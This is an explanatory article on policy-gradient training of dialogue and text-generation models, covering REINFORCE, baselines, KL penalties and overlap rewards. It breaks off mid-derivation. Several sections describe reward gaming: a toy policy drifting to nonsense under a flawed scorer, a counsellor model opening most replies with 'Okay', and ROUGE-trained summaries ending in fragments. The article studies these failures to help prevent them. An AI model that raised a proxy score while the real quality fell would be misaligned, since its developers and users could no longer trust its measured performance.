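# Training dialogue systems with policy gradients: REINFORCE, reward design and reward gaming

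## How REINFORCE trains a language model to reply

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current systems use a language model, a neural network that reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers usually first train the network to imitate recorded text. Reinforcement learning adds a second kind of training, in which the model writes replies, a person or a program gives each reply a number called the reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, meaning the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next word and therefore to each possible reply.

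REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Williams derived it for networks of units with random outputs, without addressing language, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues applied it to summaries, translations and image captions in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), and Li, Monroe and colleagues used it for open-ended chat in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016). Reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the computing power used to train language models, according to Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). The algorithms have been refined since 1992 but still use a recognisable form of Williams's gradient.

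The hard part of training a model for conversation is choosing the reward, because nobody has a formula for good conversation. Developers use a number to stand in for it, and training pushes that number up whether or not the conversation improves.

### Learning from recorded replies

A language model writes a reply one word at a time. (Current models work in tokens, which may be pieces of words; "word" will do for both.) If the message is x and the reply y consists of the words w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the reply is a product, in which each word depends on the message and on the words before it:

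p(y | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Likelihood training, the ordinary supervised method, raises the log probability that the network gives to the replies in the data. At each position the network receives the recorded words so far, and the loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the next recorded word.

In chat, this often produces the reply "I don't know". Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and listed its most probable answers. For "How old are you?" the top answer was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79. "I'm fine" was next at −1.06, and "Twenty-five" was far down the list at −1.64. Yet only 0.45% of the training sentences contained the phrase "I don't know".

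Half a percent can be enough because dull responses, the generic replies that fit almost any message, are all dull in much the same way, while good replies differ from one another, as *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) puts it. Suppose a hundred people are asked their age. Ten say "I don't know" and the other ninety each give a different age or wording. A model that fits these data perfectly assigns 10% probability to "I don't know" and 1% to every other reply. If the system then outputs its most probable reply, it produces "I don't know" every time, although nine people in ten answered the question.

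So the model's probabilities may be accurate, and dull replies come partly from always picking the most probable reply. Training settings also contribute. In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020), reasonable baseline models usually gave "I don't know" a higher probability than the recorded reply, but tuning the training settings cut this to under 5% of cases. Likelihood training doesn't make dull replies inevitable, but it has no term that penalizes a reply for closing the conversation down.

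The other long-standing complaint is that errors build up. During training, the network only continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own output, a mismatch that Ranzato and colleagues call exposure bias. One odd word produces a context unlike those in the training data, so the next prediction is less reliable and another odd word is more likely.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) put bounds on how much a model's errors can build up as it continues its own text. If the model makes an average error of ε per word when it continues the correct text, its total error over T words of its own text lies between Tε (no build-up) and T²ε (the worst case). They then measured the build-up in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as it continued 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles up to a length of 512 tokens. The growth was close to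 quadratic. Error exceeded the no-build-up level by about 61% when the model always took its most probable word, and by 39% when it drew words at random according to their probabilities. They used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same articles, as the standard of correct text, so the figures measure distance from a better model and not from people. Errors also have far less room to build up in a fifteen-word chat reply than in an encyclopedia article.

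Researchers have disputed how much this mismatch matters. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) examined whether models recover from their own bad openings. The mismatch persists in newer models, though. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports tests on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on text from much larger models. Its errors accumulated quickly once it had to continue its own text. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes supervised training as off-policy learning, meaning that the policy being trained did not produce the text it learns from. Training on the model's own samples removes that mismatch, though it may introduce other problems.

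### Replying as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning describes a task with four terms. The state is the situation the learner faces, the action is what it does there, the reward is the number it receives in return, and the episode is the period over which rewards count. These terms can be applied to dialogue at more than one scale.

| Level | State | Action | Reward | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
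| Word | the message and the words written so far | the next word | usually nothing until the last word, then one score | one reply |
| Reply | the conversation so far | a whole reply | a score for that reply | one reply |
| Conversation | the conversation so far | a whole reply | scores along the way or at the end, added up | the whole conversation |

Arora and colleagues use the word-level description, in which adding a word to the text moves the learner to the next state. Li, Monroe and colleagues treat the whole reply as the action. Their state is the previous two turns, and the set of actions is infinite because a reply can be any length.

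When one reply gets one score, the mathematics is the same whether each word or the whole reply counts as an action, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. Scoring a whole conversation does make a difference. When Li, Monroe and colleagues let two copies of an earlier chatbot talk to each other, the pair ended up repeating "See you later" endlessly. Each "See you later" is a reasonable answer to the one before, so only a reward that covers several turns can reflect the fact that the conversation is going nowhere.

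### The gradient

Write p(y) for the policy's probability of a reply and r(y) for its reward. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average over all the replies the policy might write:

J = E[r] = Σ p(y) r(y)

The sum runs over every possible reply. The network's parameters affect J only through p(y), so the gradient of J, the list of rates at which J changes with each parameter, is

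∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

No computer can work through every possible reply. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y), and therefore ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y). Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own replies:

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y) = E[r(y) ∇log p(y)]

REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the expected reward from samples. The model writes a reply y and receives a reward for it. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the reply's log-probability, ∇log p(y), which is then multiplied by the reward. Likelihood training uses the same gradient, but takes y from the data and gives it a weight of one.

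This formula uses the reward as a plain number and never takes its derivative, so the reward need not be differentiable or even have a formula of its own. Ranzato and colleagues needed this property because they wanted to train on BLEU, a score that counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Such a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope. A person's judgment of a reply can also serve as the reward.

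Training usually subtracts a reference value b, the baseline, from the reward:

∇J = E[(r(y) − b) ∇log p(y)]

The average does not change, because the subtracted part comes to nothing:

E[b ∇log p(y)] = b Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = b Σ ∇p(y) = b ∇ Σ p(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all replies sum to one for any parameters, so their gradients sum to zero. The difference r(y) − b is the advantage of the reply. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

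This proof holds only if b does not depend on which reply the policy samples. b may depend on the message or on earlier rewards, and Williams suggests using a running average of those rewards. Li, Monroe and colleagues describe a baseline network that takes both the message and the generated reply as input. Taken literally, the proof does not cover that baseline, unless the network's input for each word includes only the words before it. Later systems often use group or leave-one-out baselines, which compare a reply with other replies sampled for the same message.

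In Williams's notation, each weight changes by a small positive factor times (r − b) times the derivative of the log-probability. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". He proved that the average update points in a direction in which the expected reward rises, but not that training reaches a good solution. In the simplest version he discusses, the learner always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse of two actions. His simulations were slow even when they succeeded, and he found that some of the more obvious reward functions had "severe false maxima".

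### Three answers to "How old are you?"

A small example makes the quantities concrete. Li, Monroe and colleagues show a chatbot that answers "How old are you?" with "I'm 16", and a version trained by reinforcement learning that adds a question of its own. Let a policy have just these two answers and the dull one, with invented probabilities and rewards:

| Reply | Probability | Reward | Exact gradient on its logit |
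|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.6 | 0 | −0.15 |
| "I'm 16" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.075 |

The expected reward is J = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. The network produces raw scores, called logits, and turns them into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For such a policy, the gradient of J with respect to a reply's logit is p(y)(r(y) − J), where p(y) is the reply's probability and r(y) is its reward. The gradient is the same for the plain answer and the question, because the question's reward is three times as far above the average but the question is a third as likely. One step along this gradient, with a step size of 1, changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.545, 0.341 and 0.114 and raises J to 0.284.

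REINFORCE does not see these exact values. It sees one sampled reply at a time, and its estimate for the third logit is the advantage times 0.9 if the sample was the third reply, or times −0.1 if it was another:

| Sampled reply | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" (60% of samples) | 0 | 0.025 |
| "I'm 16" (30%) | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" (10%) | 0.9 | 0.675 |

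Both columns average to 0.075, as expected from the proof, but no single estimate is close to that value. Without a baseline, six in ten samples leave the model unchanged, whereas with one, each "I don't know" slightly raises the probability of the alternatives. The baseline reduces the variance from about 0.076 to about 0.041. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient still takes about 720 samples with the baseline, compared with about 1,350 without it.

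Williams notes that the average reward is not the baseline that gives the least variance, but that the best one is harder to estimate. In the example, the best baseline for the third logit is about 0.92, which would cut its variance to 0.0005. Using 0.92 for the first logit would raise its variance from 0.041, with no baseline, to 0.077, whereas the average reward is a compromise that lowers the variance for both logits.

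### The KL penalty

J does not reward variety. It is highest when the policy gives all its probability to the top-scoring reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this result distribution collapse and stress that it follows even from a perfect reward. They grant that one might want only the single best output for a task like translation, but a chatbot that always gave the same reply to a given message would be dull to talk to.

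The usual remedy keeps a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy p₀, and charges the trained policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

J′ = E[r] − β KL(p, p₀), where KL(p, p₀) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from p₀. Training subtracts β log(p(y) / p₀(y)) from the reward of each sampled reply and otherwise runs as before. This penalty depends on the model's parameters, which adds a term to the gradient, but that term is a constant times E[∇log p(y)], which is zero for the same reason the baseline term was.

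The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Putting both parts of J′ under one sum gives

J′ = −β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

Divide the expression in square brackets by its total Z over all replies, so that it becomes a proper distribution q:

q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Then J′ = β log Z − β KL(p, q). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals q, so J′ is highest when p equals q. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) makes this argument for whole sequences of states, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier.

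Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the target q as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This interpretation helps distinguish a wrong q, caused by a wrong reward, from a failure to reach q in training.

### When the reward is wrong

To see the first failure, give the policy a fourth reply, "why why why?". The reference policy produces it once in a thousand times, and that 0.001 comes out of the probability of "I don't know". It is nonsense and deserves a reward of 0, but the scoring program has a flaw and gives it 3. The formula for q then yields:

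| Policy | Share of "why why why?" | Average reward as scored | Average reward if nonsense counted 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 1.4% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 95% | 2.89 | 0.04 |

As β falls, the scored reward keeps rising. The quality it is meant to measure rises at first, because the weaker penalty also makes the good replies more likely, and then collapses. The nonsense becomes more likely than "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" when β falls below about 0.43, because its two extra units of reward then outweigh the penalty for being a hundred times rarer.

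A proxy reward is a measurable score used in place of the conversational quality that people want. Reward gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means raising the proxy while leaving that quality unchanged or making it worse. Gaming is different from collapse. A policy that gives everyone the same excellent answer has collapsed without gaming the reward, while the optimum at β = 0.5 games the reward but still spreads its probability over all four replies.

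Baldo and colleagues found the same pattern in real training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a clinical counsellor for 200 steps against a reward model, a network fitted to psychologists' preferences between replies. The reward-model score kept rising, but the trained model's score on a separate benchmark for mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on creative writing, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These habits are directly visible in the outputs, but the benchmark is also a proxy, so the drop in its score is strong evidence of gaming and not quite proof.

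The KL penalty does less to prevent gaming when the exploited reply is already likely under the reference policy. Moving all probability onto one reply incurs a penalty of β times the negative log of that reply's probability under the reference policy. This is 6.9β for "why why why?" but only 0.5β for "I don't know", so the penalty would have done little to deter the dull reply if the flawed scorer had overrated that one instead. Opening with "Okay" also incurs only a small penalty if the reference model already gives that word a fair probability.

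Training may also take a long time to reach the optimum. At the start, the exact gradient of the scored reward with respect to the logit of "why why why?" is about 0.003, compared with 0.075 for the good question, because the policy very rarely samples the nonsense reply. A developer who stops training early may therefore see only the initial improvement in replies.

### Sources of instability

A good baseline does not eliminate noise in the gradient. In the worked example, which has only three possible replies, the standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.20, nearly three times the value being estimated. Averaging over many samples reduces the noise, but each sample requires generating a reply and obtaining a reward for it.

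Good samples may also be too rare to learn from. Ranzato and colleagues assume a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which gives between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ possible sequences. A policy that starts from random parameters would almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding. The expected update to a reply's logit is proportional to the reply's probability, so even an excellent reply gains almost nothing while its probability is one in a million. Training therefore starts from a model that likelihood training has already made fluent. Ranzato and colleagues go further with a method called MIXER, which gradually replaces recorded words with sampled ones during training.

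Credit assignment means deciding which words or turns deserve credit or blame for a later reward. Plain REINFORCE does very little of this, because it multiplies the log-probability gradient of every word in the episode by the same advantage. Williams describes this as spreading credit or blame "uniformly over all past times".

The reply in the example can also be treated as two successive choices. The policy opens with "I'm 16" with probability 0.4, and from there it stops with probability 0.75 or goes on to ask its question with probability 0.25. A sample of the plain "I'm 16" has an advantage of 0.25, so the update makes both the opening and stopping after it more likely. But stopping is the worse choice at that point, because it earns a reward of 0.5 and the average reward after "I'm 16" is 0.625. Over many samples the error averages out. A baseline of 0.625 for the second choice would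 give stopping an advantage of −0.125, so the update from each such sample would make stopping less likely. This adds no bias, because a baseline may depend on the words already written.

In a conversation of many turns, REINFORCE spreads the credit across hundreds of words, most of which had little to do with the outcome. Williams points out that when rewards arrive along the way, a potentially better method is to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it.

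Finally, Williams assumes that the distribution of rewards for a given input and output stays fixed, but it changes if the developers retrain the scorer during the run or if users change their minds. Baldo and colleagues change it on purpose. Every five training steps, a second language model looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour and proposes deductions for them. In their tests, this kept quality rising for longer.

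A baseline averaged from past rewards can still be too high or too low after the reward function changes. If a new deduction takes 0.5 off every reply's reward in the example, the advantage of "I'm 16" drops from 0.25 to −0.25. Training then makes that reply less likely each time the model samples it, until the running average falls below the reply's new reward.

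## Word-overlap scores as the reward

Researchers already use word-overlap scores to grade translations and summaries, and these scores can also serve as a reward. A program counts the words that the system's output shares with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input. In dialogue, the reference is the recorded reply. Counting takes very little compute, so a training run can score millions of samples.

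### How BLEU and ROUGE count

BLEU, which began as a score for machine translation, measures precision, the share of the output's words and longer word sequences that also occur in the reference. Suppose the message is "What are you doing tonight?" and the reference is the recorded reply, "nothing much just reading". The sensible answer "i am going to the movies" has 0 of 6 words matching, while the garbled "nothing much just nothing" has 3 of 4. The second "nothing" doesn't count because BLEU clips each word's count at the number of times the word occurs in the reference. Without clipping, "nothing nothing nothing nothing" would have 4 of 4 words matching.

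Let pₙ be the clipped precision for sequences of n words. BLEU-N combines the precisions up to length N:

BLEU-N = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The brevity penalty b equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. The one-word reply "nothing" has a perfect p₁, but the brevity penalty cuts its BLEU-1 to about 0.05.

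ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count the single words and two-word sequences, respectively, that the output shares with a reference text. They originally measured recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and combines precision and recall.

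| Reply | Single-word precision | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "i am going to the movies" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "nothing much just nothing" | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| "not much just reading" | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The last reply means the same as the recorded one but scores no higher than the nonsense. The usual version, BLEU-4, gives all three replies zero because none of them shares a four-word sequence with the reference. BLEU was designed for whole test sets with several references per sentence, where such accidents average out, but a reward has to score one reply at a time.

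### Overlap scores against human ratings

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared these scores with people's judgments of chat replies. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical-support chats. Each conversation came with five candidate replies: one that a person wrote, one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, and three from dialogue models. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how well each reply fitted, from 1 to 5, and the analysis left out two who agreed too little with the others. These are the rank correlations with the human ratings:

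| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, none of the automatic scores has a statistically significant correlation with the human ratings. On Twitter, BLEU-2 has the highest correlation, at 0.36, but this falls to 0.20 once common function words and punctuation are removed, which means much of the agreement came from material that carries little meaning. Replies whose length differed from that of the recorded reply by more than about six words had an average BLEU-1 of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the rest, although the raters liked the two groups about equally. A policy trained on BLEU-1 would therefore gain reward by matching the usual length of a recorded reply, regardless of content.

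BLEU-4 would also give REINFORCE very little signal, because only four of the replies scored above one billionth. The correlation of 0.34 comes from a smoothing constant that gives tiny amounts of credit for shorter matches.

The test covered only 100 replies per dataset, with a single reference each. More references help somewhat, but Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard BLEU did not correlate strongly with human judgment even with several references. They suggested learning a metric from human ratings instead. Their experiment also did not include replies optimised to score well on BLEU. Even a modest correlation across ordinary replies may disappear among replies from a policy trained to maximise BLEU.

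### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues trained on overlap scores in three tasks outside dialogue: writing headlines for news articles, translating German subtitles into English, and captioning images. Plain REINFORCE from random parameters never converged in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, moves from likelihood training to REINFORCE a few words at a time:

1. Train the network on recorded text by likelihood alone, for 20 or 25 passes through the data, depending on the task.
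2. Keep likelihood training for all but the last two or three words of each sequence. For those, let the model sample its own words, score the finished sequence, and update with REINFORCE. Do this for five passes.
3. Hand over another two or three words to REINFORCE and train for five more passes.
4. Repeat until REINFORCE covers the sequence. For headlines, which had a limit of 15 words, seven rounds of two words leave only the first word under likelihood training.

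The early rounds are easy because the model chooses only the end of each sentence. According to Ranzato and colleagues, a trained language model on one of their datasets has about 50 plausible words to choose from at each position, which makes roughly 2,500 plausible two-word endings. The model practises finishing sentences before it has to sample a whole one.

MIXER also uses a baseline for each word. A small linear model predicts the final reward from the network's internal state at that point in the text.

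Compared with likelihood training, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 in translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 in captioning, and raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 for headlines. The reward may not account for all of these gains. Data as Demonstrator, a simpler method with no reward, feeds the model some of its own words during training but still has it predict the recorded next word. It reached 20.12 BLEU in translation but did worse than likelihood training on headlines, so the reward seems to have mattered there.

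The headline results also show that training on one word-overlap score can lower another. MIXER trained on ROUGE-2 had a BLEU of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for likelihood training and 9.32 for MIXER trained on BLEU, even though both scores count words shared with the same reference headline. The likely reason is that ROUGE-2 in this experiment was pure recall, which doesn't penalize superfluous words. The paper prints sample headlines but has no human ratings to show which model wrote better ones.

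### The model's own greedy output as the baseline

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, replaced the learned baseline with something simpler. For each input the model produces two outputs. It samples one, y, in the usual way, and writes the other, ŷ, greedily, taking the most probable word at every step. The program scores both, and the gradient estimate for the expected reward is

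(r(y) − r(ŷ)) ∇log p(y)

A sample becomes more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy output, which is what the system would currently produce in use. Using the greedy output's score as the baseline adds no bias, since the greedy output does not depend on which sample the model drew. It requires no second network, only one more generated text per input.

How well the self-critical baseline works depends on the greedy output. In the "How old are you?" example, the greedy reply is "I don't know", with a reward of 0, so at first the baseline is no better than having none. In captioning, by contrast, greedy captions started out much better than sampled ones. This made the gradient noisier than with a learned baseline during the first pass through the data, but it was less noisy after that. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) reduces the variance further by changing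 the baseline again.

However, no baseline corrects a flawed reward. When the reward is single-word precision and the greedy answer to "What are you doing tonight?" is "nothing much just nothing", a sampled "i am going to the movies" has an advantage of −0.75, so training makes this sensible reply less likely.

Rennie and colleagues mostly trained on CIDEr, a captioning score that gives extra weight to distinctive word sequences. On the same network, likelihood training reached 90.9, MIXER 104.9 and self-critical training 106.3, so changing the training objective mattered far more than changing the baseline. They also trained a separate model on each of four scores and evaluated every model on all four. One of the four, METEOR, also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches.

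| Score | Likelihood training | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on BLEU | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

Each model scored highest on the metric it was trained on. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, while training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points and lowered the other three. Checking scores that were not part of the reward is an easy way to catch a policy exploiting a quirk of one formula. Somebody still has to read the output to find faults that all the formulas miss.

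### Higher scores, unimpressed readers

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward. Five raters then scored each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
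|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst summaries. One summary, about a racing driver who missed a grand prix, begins with two good sentences and ends "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. Raters saw many such fragments near the ends of summaries. When ROUGE-2 was the reward, summaries ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

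This is a clear case of reward gaming. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) explains that ROUGE's known flaws are likely to be amplified when it is both the reward and the evaluation metric. The policy loses some of the fluency it learned from likelihood training because ROUGE barely measures fluency.

The remedy that Paulus and colleagues found was to keep likelihood training going alongside:

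loss = γ × (reinforcement loss) + (1 − γ) × (likelihood loss)

They set γ to 0.9984, partly to correct for the very different sizes of the two losses, so the small weight on likelihood doesn't by itself mean that it has little influence. The likelihood term acts much like the KL penalty, except that it keeps the model close to recorded text. The model trained on both losses kept only about half of the ROUGE-1 gain but got the best human ratings of the three.

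*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a translation model trained by likelihood, then refined with a mixture of likelihood and expected reward. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, Google used a variant called GLEU, which pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall. "Nothing much just nothing" would score 0.6 on GLEU. The baseline was the average reward of 15 samples for the same sentence.

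From English to French, refinement with reinforcement learning raised the BLEU of eight models working together from 40.35 to 41.16. On 500 sentences, human raters gave the translations 4.46 out of 6 before refinement and 4.44 after it, compared with 4.82 for human translations. From English to German, refinement slightly lowered the average test-set BLEU of single models. Google's paper says that 500 sentences may be too few, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, and that BLEU may not match what readers value. The ratings don't show that refinement did harm, but Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because it doubted that anything but BLEU was improving.

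These experiments are on translation and summarisation rather than dialogue, but they are still relevant because both tasks should be easier cases for an overlap score. The source text determines most of what a good output has to contain, so good outputs tend to share words. A message such as "What are you doing tonight?" barely constrains the reply, so an overlap reward would presumably do worse in dialogue.

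### Does the reward cause the gains?

Even the improvement in BLEU may have little to do with the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the gains may come from a sharpening of the output distribution, which they call the peakiness effect. A trained translation model already puts most of its probability on a few words, so REINFORCE mostly samples those and rarely samples better words that have low probability. Because BLEU is never negative, REINFORCE raises the probability of whatever it samples unless a baseline is subtracted from the reward.

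They tested this with a constant reward, which carries no information about which answer is better. In the example with three answers to "How old are you?", suppose every answer gets a reward of 1, there is no baseline, and the policy is updated with one step of size 1. If the sample is "I don't know", its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.74. Sampling either of the other two answers would lower it, and the average change in every logit is zero. Yet the distribution still gets sharper on average. The probability of the most likely answer after the step averages 0.66, up from 0.60. Subtracting a baseline of 1 would prevent any change, because every advantage would be zero.

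Choshen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 10,000 next-word distributions from a real translation model. A single step with constant reward lowered the average entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, from 2.9 to 2.85. In a second simulation, the correct word had a reward of 2, the ten words that were most likely at the start had a reward of 1, and all others had 0. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the correct word the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability had barely changed after a million steps. When they trained a translation model with a reward based on BLEU, the score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73, while entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. When the model's first choice was wrong, the right word was outside its top three about half the time.

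The most awkward finding for REINFORCE was that, in real translation training, a constant reward improved BLEU about as much as a meaningful one. If that held generally, a model could never learn much from feedback beyond what it had already learned from likelihood training.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test under more conditions. Their task was again German to English, on transcribed talks. One model had already trained on the same talks. The other had trained on a different collection, WMT15, and so had more to learn. Both then received BLEU scores as rewards. The table gives the BLEU of their translations when the system searched over five candidates at a time:

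| Training | Model that knew the talks | Model new to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training, a method related to REINFORCE, samples several translations (five here) and weighs them against one another. Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not maximise the expected reward, but it still performed best here.

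The first column partly explains the original finding. When a model has little left to learn, every method gains about half a point at most, and a useless reward is hard to tell from a useful one. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) likewise notes that strong systems are hard to improve with reinforcement learning. The difference is clear in the second column, where the constant reward produced no gain, and only 0.09 points with a learning rate ten times smaller. Yet the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than the real reward did, so sharpening cannot be what produced the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that flattening the distribution during training, so that less likely words were sampled more often, moved more of the correct words out of the lowest ranks.

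That is good evidence that policy gradients respond to the reward they are given, provided there is something to learn and a baseline lets the model move away from bad samples as well as towards good ones. It doesn't show whether people would prefer the translations, because BLEU was both the reward and the test metric. A policy trained to raise ROUGE can likewise learn to produce sentence fragments.

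When reference texts are available, training on them directly may work better than using them to compute a reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer fine-tuned the second model on the reference translations by likelihood, and it scored 29.38, higher than with any reinforcement method they tried. They think reinforcement learning is mainly useful when a score is available but a reference text is not.

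## Hand-written rewards for good conversation

An overlap score requires a recorded reply for comparison. Developers can instead list the qualities of a good reply and write a formula to score each one. Li and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, where two copies of a chatbot talked to each other while a program scored every turn without human ratings or recorded replies.

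The hand-written rewards were meant mainly to discourage dull responses. In the lecture slides *Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li (2016) put these at 30% of an ordinary model's output. Li considered banning the phrase "I don't know" but gave up on the idea because the ban would also have to cover variants such as "I don't know!!", "I don't have a clue", "I haven't the faintest idea" and "How should I know?"

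### Three formulas and their weights

Let a be the reply to be scored, m the message it answers and c the turn before that. p₀ is a supervised model trained on recorded dialogue and kept fixed during reinforcement learning. All logarithms are natural.

Ease of answering depends on what is likely to come after the reply. Li and colleagues drew up a list of eight dull responses, including "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about", and computed how likely the supervised model was to answer a with each of them:

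r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log p₀(s | a)

The sum runs over the eight dull responses s, and Nₛ is the number of words in s. The reward rises as the dull responses become less likely. Eight phrases don't cover every dull reply, but Li and colleagues expected the others to become less likely too, because the network represents similar phrases with similar vectors.

Because of the logarithm, r₁ rises by the same amount for every hundredfold drop in a dull response's probability. Suppose the list contained only "I have no idea", which has four words. Cutting its probability from one in ten to one in a thousand would raise r₁ by 1.15. Cutting it from one in ten thousand to one in a million would raise r₁ by the same amount, although nobody talking to the chatbot would notice the second change.

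Information flow is meant to stop an agent from repeating itself:

r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

Here h and h′ are the vectors that the network computes for the agent's previous turn and its new one. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so an exact repetition earns no reward and a different turn earns a positive reward.

A reply could do well on both formulas and still be ungrammatical or beside the point. Semantic coherence is there to prevent this:

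r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log p₀(a | c, m) + (1/Nₘ) log p_b(m | a)

Nₐ and Nₘ are the lengths of the reply and the message in words. The backward model, p_b, learned from the same data with messages and replies swapped, so it guesses the message from the reply. Li and colleagues call r₃ mutual information, and the backward term shows why. By Bayes' rule,

log p(m | a) = log [p(a | m) / p(a)] + log p(m)

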